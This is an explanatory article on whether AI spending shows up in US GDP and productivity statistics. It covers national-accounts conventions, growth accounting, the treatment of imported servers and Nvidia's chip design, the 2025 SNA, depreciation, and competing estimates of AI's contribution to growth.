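# Does AI investment show up as real output in productivity statistics yet?

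## What do GDP and productivity statistics measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise measured output in two ways. When companies build data centres and buy chips and software, statisticians count that spending as investment, a part of gross domestic product (GDP), as soon as it happens. Later, people who work with AI may produce more per hour, which is a gain in productivity. The first effect is easy to see in the United States, where most of the spending takes place. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, described the economy as "supercharged" by AI investment and consumer spending. Economists still disagree about the second effect. *Q1 2026*, an assessment from the Productivity Institute, a British research centre, put the trend in US productivity growth at 2.5% a year, up from under 2% between 2009 and 2019, but also raised doubts about the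 count of working hours behind that rate. Productivity growth can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Two ways to count GDP

GDP is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period, less the goods and services that producers use up along the way. In the United States the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles it. The best-known method adds up what final buyers spend:

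GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption. I is investment, which includes business spending on buildings, equipment and software, plus new housing and changes in inventories. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports.

GDP subtracts imports (M) to remove foreign goods already counted in the first four terms. Those terms include foreign goods because, as BEA (2025) explains, sources such as retail sales data do not separate imported goods from domestic ones. The subtraction does not mean that imports reduce production. If a company pays $100,000 for an imported machine, investment and imports each rise by $100,000, and GDP does not change. If an American dealer sold the machine, the dealer's margin does count toward GDP, because the dealer's service took place in the United States.

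The other method adds up the value added by each producer, which is its output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it buys and uses up in making something else. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, explains the idea with a car and its tyres. The prices in this version of the example are invented. A rubber company sells $100 of rubber to a tyre maker, which sells $400 of tyres to a car plant, which sells the finished car for $30,000. Value added is $100 for the rubber company, $300 for the tyre maker and $29,600 for the car plant. The sum is $30,000, the price the final buyer paid.

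The two methods agree because each sale between firms is added to the sum as the seller's output and subtracted as the buyer's input, which leaves only sales to final users. Adding up firms' total sales instead would count the tyres twice and the rubber three times. That larger total, called gross output, was $26.2 trillion in the United States in 2007, when GDP was $14.5 trillion.

The convention that matters most for AI is that BEA treats anything a business uses in production for more than a year as a fixed asset, and counts its purchase as investment, which is final spending. A car plant uses up the tyres it buys, but a courier firm uses a car for years, so the car is a fixed asset. The firm does not subtract the price of the car from its value added, so the car adds $30,000 to GDP whether a family or a courier firm buys it. If the firm spent the $30,000 on legal advice instead, the lawyers'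 value added would rise, the firm's would fall by the same amount, and GDP would not change unless the firm sold more as a result. BEA has counted software as a fixed asset since 1999, and research and development since 2013. GDP is "gross" because it does not deduct the wear on these assets.

### Real growth, annual rates and contributions

Nominal GDP, which BEA calls current-dollar GDP, adds up spending at the prices people paid. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so its growth reflects growth in quantities. BEA illustrates this with fruit. In the first year, shoppers buy 10 pieces of one fruit at 20 cents and 30 pieces of another at 10 cents, and spend $5. The next year they buy 20 of each, at 25 cents and 20 cents, and spend $9. Nominal spending has risen by 80%. The quantity of fruit has risen by 20% measured at first-year prices, but by only 6% measured at second-year prices.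 Neither set of prices is more correct, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, which gives 12.7%, and attributes the rest of the 80% to prices.

Changes in quality make real output harder to measure. If a new computer does more than last year's model, BEA counts the improvement as extra quantity, which requires a price index (a deflator) that holds quality constant. Most of BEA's price indexes come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which for many products uses regressions to estimate how much of a price change comes from changed features. Any error in the deflator carries over into real output, which matters a lot for computing. If firms spend the same sum on servers as last year, but each dollar buys twice the computing power, the quality-adjusted price has halved and real investment has doubled.

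BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. In BEA's example, real GDP rose 0.99%, from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, which compounds to 4.0% over four quarters. Similarly, the 4.3% rate in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) means the economy was a little over 1% larger than in the previous quarter.

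Compounding quarterly growth to an annual rate magnifies noise as well as growth. Annualised GDP growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Annualising also makes revisions look bigger. BEA estimates each quarter's GDP three times over three months. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4%, and the later revision to 4.3% made headlines but corresponds to about a fifth of one per cent of GDP. Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are steadier and can differ widely from annualised rates. US output per hour rose at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity* page, but by only 2.1% over the year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

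Much of the debate about AI spending uses percentage-point contributions, which divide GDP growth among its components. In the fourth quarter of 2003, consumer spending contributed 2.2 points of the 3.6% growth in GDP, which BEA interprets to mean that GDP would have grown by 1.4% if consumer spending had not changed. A component's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 25% adds about half a point, so a small, fast-growing category can account for a good part of a year's growth. The share has to be calculated from current-dollar figures. Inflation-adjusted dollar levels value today's computers at the prices of a past reference year, when the same computing power cost far more, so they exaggerate computers' share of the economy.

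Subtracting one category's contribution from GDP growth doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without that spending. If companies had not built data centres, they might have spent the money on something else, and the electricians might have worked on other sites. Imports cause another problem, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) points out. If a rise in inventories makes the largest contribution to growth but the extra inventories all came from abroad, the spending table counts them as growth under inventories and subtracts the same amount under imports.

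### Output per hour, and what lies behind it

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. BLS publishes it, using BEA's output figures and its own estimate of the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. The headline rate covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out government, households and nonprofit institutions. BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the bureau's methods handbook, explains that these sectors are excluded because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn, so output and labour move together almost by construction and productivity hardly changes. If a state school or a nonprofit hospital used AI to get far more done, the gain would not appear in the headline rate.

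Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because the workforce has become more skilled, or because firms get more out of the same people and equipment. The economist Robert Solow worked out in 1957 how to tell these apart. He wrote output as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K is capital input, L is labour input and A stands for whatever lets the same inputs yield more. Growth in A is total factor productivity (TFP) growth. No one can observe it directly, so BLS calculates it as a remainder:

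TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to capital and to labour, and they sum to 1. Labour growth here is growth in hours plus growth in "labour composition", the shift towards workers with more education and experience. Now subtract the growth in hours from output growth, and the same equation rearranges into the growth-accounting identity:

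labour productivity growth = (capital share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour share × growth in labour composition) + TFP growth

Economists call the first term on the right capital deepening. BLS calls it the contribution of capital intensity.

In an invented example, capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. Over a year, output grows by 3%, hours by 1%, capital by 4% and labour composition by 0.5%. Labour productivity therefore grows by 2%. Capital per hour grows by 3%, so capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points, of that growth. Labour composition contributes 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 points. The remaining 0.5 points are TFP growth.

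Now suppose firms buy enough extra AI servers to raise growth in capital per hour from 3% to 4%, and import all of them so that the purchases themselves don't add to the output figures. The figures in the accounts then depend on what the servers do.

| Invented case | Capital deepening | Worker composition | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
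| Extra servers earn a normal return | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Extra servers sit idle | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| No extra servers, but firms learn to get more from what they have | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With the idle servers, TFP growth drops from 0.5 to 0.1 even though nothing in the economy has got worse. This happens because BLS builds up the capital stock from past investment and counts each new asset at full efficiency, whether or not anyone is using it. If companies build capacity well ahead of demand, measured TFP growth is lower until the demand arrives.

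The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that markets are perfectly competitive and returns to scale are constant. Capital's share of income shows what capital contributes to output only if both assumptions hold. If a server yields its owner's customers much more than it costs them, the surplus is counted as total factor productivity, not capital deepening.

Labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) attributes 0.9 points of that growth to capital, 0.4 to labour composition and 0.8 to TFP (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). According to BLS, TFP growth reflects efficiency improvements, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as technological change. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in the other measurements. If BLS undercounted the growth in hours, growth in both labour productivity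 and TFP would be overstated.

### Three claims about "AI in the data"

People who say that AI is now visible in the economic data may mean that companies are spending a lot on it, that it has given workers more capital, or that the economy is getting more output from the same inputs. Each claim needs a different statistic.

Spending on AI appears in GDP, mostly under investment. BEA publishes GDP every quarter, beginning with an advance estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends. That estimate relies on spending data alone, so spending is the earliest sign of AI in the accounts. According to BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020), value added by industry comes only with the third estimate, so it takes some months to learn which industries produced the growth. The accounts have no line labelled "AI", so analysts have to choose which categories to count. The spending does not raise labour productivity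 by itself, because the people who build a data centre add to hours worked as well as to output.

Capital deepening is an increase in capital per worker. BLS publishes estimates of it once a year, and the 2026 release came out in March. BLS uses only six broad asset classes for the most recent year, compared with 90 for earlier years, so that release showed information-processing equipment and software separately only up to 2024. It therefore doesn't show how much servers added to capital per hour in 2025.

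Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the official measure closest to what most people mean when they say AI will make the economy more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it annually and adds a breakdown by industry later in the year in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. These figures combine all causes of TFP growth, so separating out AI's part takes further evidence.

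News reports usually cite quarterly labour productivity, which BLS publishes about five weeks after the quarter ends. Its growth combines capital deepening, changes in worker composition and TFP growth, so the quarterly figure alone cannot show whether a good quarter came from firms buying a lot of equipment or learning to use what they already owned. The figure is also provisional. BLS published the 3.6% rate for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November, almost three weeks before BEA raised its estimate of that quarter's GDP growth by nearly a full percentage point.

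## How does spending on AI enter GDP?

The effect of AI spending on GDP depends on how statisticians classify what companies and households buy. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that BEA's product tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws, but no product category covers AI alone. Most purchases can still be sorted by asking whether the buyer is a final user, whether the product lasts more than a year, and whether it was made in the United States.

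### Buildings, power and servers

A data-centre building counts as investment during construction, well before any computer inside it runs. The Census Bureau publishes the value of this construction monthly. Transformers, cooling systems and network equipment are fixed assets too, and a power company that builds a plant to supply the site is also investing. The electricity the data centre buys is an intermediate input because the centre uses it up.

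Technology companies' reported capital spending doesn't match the investment counted in US GDP. The companies' totals include land and leave out leased capacity (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Buying land adds nothing to GDP beyond agents' and lawyers' fees, because the land wasn't produced. A leased building does count, as investment by whoever had it built. The company totals are also worldwide. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than half of it in the United States, according to Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Anything Microsoft builds in Ireland counts as Irish investment.

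BEA records servers under "computers and peripheral equipment", along with ordinary office computers. Many servers are imported from Mexico and Vietnam. Since GDP subtracts imports, an imported server adds only the American seller's margin, if there is one. GDP also subtracts imported parts. If an American assembler imports $80 of chips and boards and sells a finished server for $100, investment rises by $100 and imports by $80. GDP rises by $20, which is the assembler's value added. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI spending has added less to growth than the investment figures alone suggest because of these imports.

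### Software and model training

In a hypothetical example from Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak's *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service program with AI built in. The software firm spends $20 on inputs such as rent and electricity. BEA records $100 of investment in software, and GDP rises by $100, of which $80 is the software firm's value added and $20 is its suppliers'.

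In another case, the telephone company makes the program itself. It spends $50 developing the AI, which BEA classifies as research and development (R&D), and $50 building the application around it, which BEA classifies as software. GDP again rises by $100, although the company has sold nothing, because national accountants treat it as having produced an asset for its own use and value that asset at what it cost to make. R&D and software are both intellectual property products, so how the company divides its spending between them doesn't affect GDP.

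Training a large AI model follows the second pattern. Suppose an AI company pays a cloud provider $100 million for computing and its own researchers $50 million to train a model it will use for more than a year. The model is an asset valued at its cost of $150 million, and GDP rises by that amount if all the work took place in the United States. If the company had used the same computing to answer customers' questions, the $100 million would have been an intermediate input, and GDP would have risen only by what final customers paid.

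In practice, whether model training counts as investment depends on how companies report their spending. Carpinelli and colleagues count training as investment only if the company books the computing as R&D. BEA bases its R&D estimates on surveys by the US National Science Foundation, which first asked businesses about AI-related R&D for 2019 and has not asked consistently since. So the national accounts include some model training, but the published tables don't show how much.

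### Cloud computing, tokens and subscriptions

Most firms that use AI buy services from other companies rather than build their own systems. They rent computing from a cloud provider, pay for a chatbot per user, or pay AI companies per token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. These services are intermediate inputs when a firm uses them up in producing something else.

Highfill and colleagues describe a software firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is value added at the AI company and $75 is value added at the software firm. If the firm had written the same program by hand and charged the same price, GDP would also have risen by $100. The tool raises GDP only if the firm produces more with it, say two programs in the time it used to take to write one. That gain would appear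 in the software firm's profits, and the accounts would not connect it with the AI company.

| Purchase | Where it goes in the US accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building and power equipment | Investment | Rises by the part made in the US |
| Imported servers | Investment, offset by imports | None, apart from US sellers' margins |
| Custom AI software from a US firm | Investment | Rises by the price |
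| Training a model for the firm's own use | Investment, valued at cost | Rises by the cost of US inputs |
| Tokens or cloud computing that a US firm uses up | Intermediate input | None, unless the firm's final output rises |
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption | Rises by the price |
| A government department's cloud computing | Government spending | Rises by the price |
| A foreign firm's use of a US data centre | Exports | Rises by the price |
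| Free use of a chatbot | Not recorded | None |

A household's $20 AI subscription counts immediately as consumption, though the household may cancel something else to pay for it. When people use AI for free, there is no final purchase to record. If an AI company rents computing to serve free users, the cloud provider's value added rises, the AI company's falls by the same amount, and GDP does not change. Advertising doesn't change this much, because advertisements, like the rented computing, are intermediate inputs for the firms that buy them.

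Exports are an exception to the rule about intermediate inputs. As BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022) explains, car parts sent to an assembly plant in Canada count as final spending because any further processing happens outside the United States. Likewise, when a German insurer runs its AI on a data centre in Virginia, the whole fee adds to US GDP, whatever the insurer does with the results. If the insurer used an American company's data centre in Frankfurt instead, the output would count towards German GDP. US exports of computer services, which include cloud computing and much that is unrelated to AI, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

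How soon new data centres raise GDP therefore depends on who buys the computing, and there are no data on how sales divide between final users and other firms. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users, because few firms outside the technology industry have adopted AI in depth. On that assumption, they expect yearly revenue from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the spending to build them. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the international rules for national accounts, describes cloud computing as mainly an intermediate input. The two views are easier to reconcile if the main customers are AI companies training models, since the computing they buy ends up counted as investment. But the revenue would then depend on the same boom that led to the data centres being built.

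### Chips designed in the United States and made abroad

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, pays contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them. It sells the chips to server makers abroad, who sell servers to American data centres. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, uses round numbers to show how GDP misses Nvidia's contribution. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the server maker charges an American data centre $50,000 for it as part of a server. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States, but BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. BEA would have to record a $30,000 export to include Nvidia's contribution. It doesn't, because the chip never crossed the US border on its way from Taiwan to the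 server maker.

BEA told Epoch AI that US customs documents do not cover such sales and that the information is not available from other sources. Other categories of trade don't include them either. TSMC pays nothing for Nvidia's designs, so there is no licence fee to count as an export of intellectual property. BEA does have a category for goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold in the same condition, and Nvidia's contractors test and package the chips before Nvidia sells them. By contrast, Apple's markup on its phones stays in GDP, because Apple imports them at the price it paid the manufacturer and adds the markup afterwards.

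The US International Trade Commission estimated that design accounts for about 45% of a chip's final value and thought that data on services exports might capture part of that value. Epoch AI found no jump in exports of computer-related services to match the jump in Nvidia's income. Taiwan's statisticians adjust for ownership, so the missing design value is not in Taiwan's GDP or any other country's.

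Epoch AI estimates that the omission has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. It approximates the missing value with the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States. This is rough but probably close, because BEA already counts the engineers' work as R&D investment and most of the rest is profit. That profit does appear in gross domestic income, which BEA calculates by adding up wages, profits and taxes. In theory, gross domestic income equals GDP, but it has its own errors, and in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP.

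### What the 2025 rulebook changes

BEA's conventions largely follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), the rules that countries agree on through the United Nations. The newest edition, the subject of the UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), is the first to treat data as an asset that firms produce.

If a retailer spends $10 million a year recording what its customers do, the older rules treat the spending as a running cost. The new rules treat it as investment if the retailer will use the data for more than a year, which makes GDP $10 million higher. The draft chapter values data that a firm collects for itself at cost, as with in-house software. Data that go stale within a year should in principle count as an intermediate input, but where statisticians can't separate the two kinds, they may treat all of it as investment and assume a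 short life. Payments to people for permission to collect their data don't count as production, because the SNA doesn't regard giving that permission as a service.

Under a special rule for training data, the cost of a database may be counted in the value of an AI program if a company assembles the database only to train that program and can't use it again. Data with other uses should be recorded separately.

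AI becomes a sub-item of computer software. Strassner's *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* describes it as an "of which" category. Software already counted as investment, so the new label does not raise GDP. It would let a country publish how much its firms invest in AI software, but servers and buildings would remain in their old categories, and a robot containing AI would still count as equipment.

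The draft also counts a software licence, including one for cloud software, as an asset if it runs for more than a year or, for practical reasons, if it runs for one year and renews automatically. A firm that buys an AI subscription on an annual licence that renews automatically would therefore be investing, while a firm that pays for the same program month by month would be buying an intermediate input. If firms switched from monthly to annual contracts of this kind, measured GDP would rise even if nobody used more AI.

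*Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025) sets 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt these rules, with European Union countries likely to start in 2029. (BPM7 is the matching rulebook for international trade and payments.) The target is not binding, and an International Monetary Fund presentation, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026), kept the same dates. The strategy also asks countries to recalculate earlier years, so GDP figures for the 2020s will probably change. Statistics Canada has already been working on estimates of investment in data since 2019, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (ISI World Statistics Congress, 2025), and BEA staff have studied how counting data as an asset would affect US productivity growth.

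The way GDP records chip design may take longer to fix. For more than a decade, international guidelines have called for recording sales like Nvidia's as exports. BEA declined to change its main accounts in 2014, partly because it lacked data and partly because people objected to counting goods made overseas as American exports.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplements the SNA with more detailed guidance. Its handbook on digital supply and use tables shows how to separate digital products, including cloud services, from the broader categories in which they are now counted. Its handbook on intellectual property recommends valuing assets that firms make for their own use at the cost of making them when no market price exists. Under this method, if one laboratory spends $1 billion training a failed AI model and another spends $1 billion training a successful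 one, the accounts show the same investment for both.

### A $10 billion data centre, year by year

Suppose a company builds a data centre in the United States for $10 billion, spending $6 billion on imported servers and $4 billion on buildings, power equipment and installation from American firms. All the figures in this example are invented, and each compares the outcome with an otherwise identical economy without the data centre.

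In year 1, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion. If the builders and electricians produce about as much per hour as the average worker, labour productivity doesn't change, and neither does TFP, because the extra output came from extra inputs. The country now has $10 billion more capital, though only $4 billion of it counted toward GDP.

In year 2 the data centre is finished, so GDP loses the $4 billion that construction had added, which lowers that year's growth. Offsetting this would require starting another data centre of the same size, and adding to growth again would require a bigger one.

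Meanwhile the first centre opens and sells $2.5 billion of computing a year to American firms. If we ignore the cost of its electricity and few staff for simplicity, the whole $2.5 billion is value added. It is also the value of the centre's capital services, the growth accountants' term for the use that firms get from their capital in a year. The effect on GDP depends on the customers.

| What customers do with the computing | GDP | Labour productivity | TFP, as $bn of output |
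|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the same as before, with the same staff | 0 | No change | −2.5 |
| Sell $2.5bn more to final buyers, with the same staff | +2.5 | Rises | 0 |
| Sell $4bn more to final buyers, with the same staff | +4.0 | Rises more | +1.5 |
| Produce the same, with $2.5bn less spent on wages | 0 | Rises, because hours fall | 0 |

If customers buy the computing and get nothing from it, the data centre's value added rises by $2.5 billion, the customers' value added falls by the same amount, and GDP does not change. TFP falls because inputs have grown and output has not. If customers use the computing to sell $2.5 billion more, GDP and labour productivity rise, and growth accounting attributes the whole gain to capital deepening. TFP rises only if customers get more out of the computing than they pay for it, as in the third case.

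Many companies hope to use AI as in the last case, with computing replacing staff. Output per hour rises, but GDP doesn't change until the people who lost their jobs find new ones. If they go on to produce $2.5 billion elsewhere, GDP ends up $2.5 billion higher, as in the second case.

If the data centre had sold its computing to firms abroad, GDP would still have risen by $2.5 billion in year 2. The gain in American labour productivity would then be evidence of demand for American computing, but not of AI making American offices more efficient.

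Real data centres may earn much more than this one. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those rents, the $10 billion centre would earn $15 billion or more a year. But they use cloud providers' published prices and assume that every rack is busy, while large customers negotiate their own terms. Rents also tend to fall once better chips arrive, which is a form of depreciation.

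### Depreciation and net domestic product

Depreciation, which national accountants call consumption of fixed capital, is the value that assets lose over a year as they wear out or become obsolete. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation, comes closer than GDP to what a country can consume in a year without running down its capital.

Suppose the $6 billion of servers lasts four years and the $4 billion of buildings and power equipment lasts forty, and that each loses value evenly. Depreciation is then $1.5 billion a year on the servers and $0.1 billion on the rest. Take the case where customers sell $2.5 billion more to final buyers:

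| Each year, in $bn | Servers last four years | Servers last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Depreciation of servers | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power equipment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in net domestic product | +0.9 | −0.6 |

GDP rises by the same amount however long the servers last. But if they are worthless after two years, the country uses up more capital than it gains in output, so net domestic product falls.

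When the servers reach the end of their lives, the company replaces them for another $6 billion. Investment and imports both rise by $6 billion, so GDP doesn't change. If an American factory had made the servers, each replacement would add $6 billion to GDP without giving the country any more servers. The faster the servers went out of date, the more often this would happen. The problem is smaller for long-lived assets such as bridges and houses, because only a small part of spending on them in any one year goes on replacement.

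Economists disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the concern that a steady supply of better chips makes old ones obsolete within a few years, and that heat wears them out sooner. They also point out that owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and that a chip that pays for itself in a year is a good investment even if it lasts only three. Statisticians can't directly observe how fast a server loses value, so they assume a service life. If they assume four years when the truth is two, they overstate net domestic product. They also overstate growth in the capital stock during a boom, which makes measured TFP growth too low.

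The OECD's manual on measuring capital separates a fall in an asset's price from a fall in the work it can do. A three-year-old server may run as fast as when it was new but sell for a fraction of its original price, because newer models do the same work more cheaply. Depreciation in net domestic product reflects the fall in price. Capital services, and therefore TFP, also depend on how much work the server can still do.

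The UN's draft chapter suggests a long service life for AI programs that improve with use, because learning from experience costs almost nothing. But a model that still works can lose its value when a competitor releases a better one. A fixed asset in the SNA must be used in production for more than a year, so a model that a laboratory replaces within a year doesn't qualify, unless what the researchers learned from it carries over into the next model.

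The new SNA will also change what "net domestic product" means. The ISWGNA, the working group of international organisations that oversees the SNA, recommended deducting the depletion of natural resources such as oil as well as depreciation. A separate measure, "domestic product, net of consumption of fixed capital", will deduct only depreciation, so it will be more useful for tracking the effect of short-lived chips.

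## How much of recent GDP growth is AI investment?

AI-linked investment is spending on data centres, servers, chips, power supply, software and model development that analysts attribute to AI. Its gross contribution to US GDP growth, which ignores imports, has been about one percentage point a year since the start of 2025. The net contribution, which subtracts imported equipment, is much less certain. Most estimates range from slightly below zero to about 0.7 points, and the figure varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

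### What the technology companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*), which could total $740 billion.

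The increase of up to $330 billion equals about 1% of US GDP, but it does not translate into a percentage point of growth. The totals include land and sites abroad, as well as a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board note that Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and delivery. Servers and networking equipment made up about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. That share probably understates how much of Amazon's current spending goes to AI, since the total includes warehouses from years ago.

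Most of the cost of a data centre is the equipment inside it. In July 2025 companies were spending about $41 billion a year on building US data centres, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). That was less than 5% of private construction excluding housing, and it had risen over the previous year by roughly 0.1% of GDP. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth therefore depend mainly on spending on computers and software.

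### The competing estimates

In 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in technology and software had accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of the year. Many people used the figure to argue that little else in the economy was growing, but it ignores imports and is a share of unusually low growth. On current estimates, GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, so anything that added one percentage point would have accounted for 1,000% of that quarter's growth. Contributions to growth are therefore easier to compare in percentage points.

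*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, estimates that information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centres together contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. It puts the contribution of information technology in 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, at 0.81 points. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing* (2026) quotes both figures and notes that the 2025 one is gross.

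Carpinelli and colleagues show that private fixed investment, which includes housing, grew at annual rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1% over the same three quarters. Computers, other information-processing equipment and software contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 points of those rates, so all other private fixed investment combined shrank in each quarter. Private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP, so technology's gross contribution to GDP growth was roughly 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Purchases of computers were still growing at an annual rate of 46% in the third quarter, but software investment fell. The three economists conclude that the boom gave an exceptional boost to demand but a much smaller one to GDP, because so much of the hardware was imported.

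Other estimates were even lower. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI contributed almost nothing to growth in 2025, and analysts at TD Securities, a Canadian investment bank, estimated that its contribution was negative late in the year. Soto and colleagues also found a very small contribution at the end of 2025, but a sizeable one at the start of 2026.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, estimated that AI accounted for between 36% and 50% of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, depending on the definition used. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared third-quarter investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips, and found that the two roughly cancelled out.

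| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Technology and software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software, R&D, data centres | Not subtracted | 0.97 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Computers, other information-processing equipment, software | Subtracted | Much smaller than the gross figure |
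| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | Almost nothing |
| TD Securities | Late 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | Negative |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Net imports of computers and parts, scaled down | 0.75 points gross, 0.14 net |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Same | Same | 1.18 points gross, 0.73 net |
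| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information-processing equipment, software, data centres | Not subtracted | 50% of growth |
| Knightley, narrow | Same | Computers and software | Not subtracted | 44% of growth |
| Knightley, net | Same | Computers, software, data centres | Net imports of computers and chips | 36% of growth |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Computers and chips | About zero |

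### Which spending counts as AI

Knightley prefers to count only computers and their accessories, because information-processing equipment also includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Doing this and leaving out data-centre buildings lowers the share of growth from 50% to 44%, though the count still includes office computers.

Soto and colleagues exclude communication equipment because it includes mobile-phone and broadcasting gear, but this also leaves out the networking equipment in data centres, which lowers their estimate. They include power facilities as a stand-in for the electricity supply that data centres need, but this also counts power lines for factories and housing estates. Rubinton and Patro count R&D, which includes some of the cost of developing AI models but also the cost of developing drugs and cars.

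AI's share of investment is hardest to estimate for software, because most software would exist without AI. In 2025 American firms invested about three times as much in software as in computers, so even modest growth in software adds a lot to the total. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent increase, allows for some overestimation, and estimates that AI investment makes up about a third of GDP growth.

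### Growth that would have happened anyway

Companies were buying more software and computers every year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Furman, Knightley, and Soto and colleagues count all the growth in their chosen categories, including what looks like a continuation of the earlier trend.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that software investment is 2.5% of GDP and was growing by 7% a year before the AI boom. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 shows it growing at an annual rate of 9.6%, which would contribute 0.24 percentage points to GDP growth. Only 2.6 points of the 9.6% are above the earlier trend, and they would contribute less than 0.07 percentage points. Subtracting the trend matters much less for computers, because purchases growing by 46% or 104% a year are far above any earlier trend.

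Soto and colleagues describe this approach, which extends the pre-2023 trend and counts everything above it as AI spending. They warn that it becomes less reliable over time, as other changes move spending away from the old trend. It also misses substitution. If a firm replaces an old customer-service program with an AI one that costs the same, its software investment stays on trend and the method finds no AI spending.

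### Which imports to subtract

The accounts do not match each import to the purchase it went into, so an analyst who wants a net figure has to decide which imports belong to the AI boom. Knightley puts US imports of computers, chips and related products at $60 billion a month, triple the level two years earlier. Exports of the same products rose from $9 billion to $17 billion a month.

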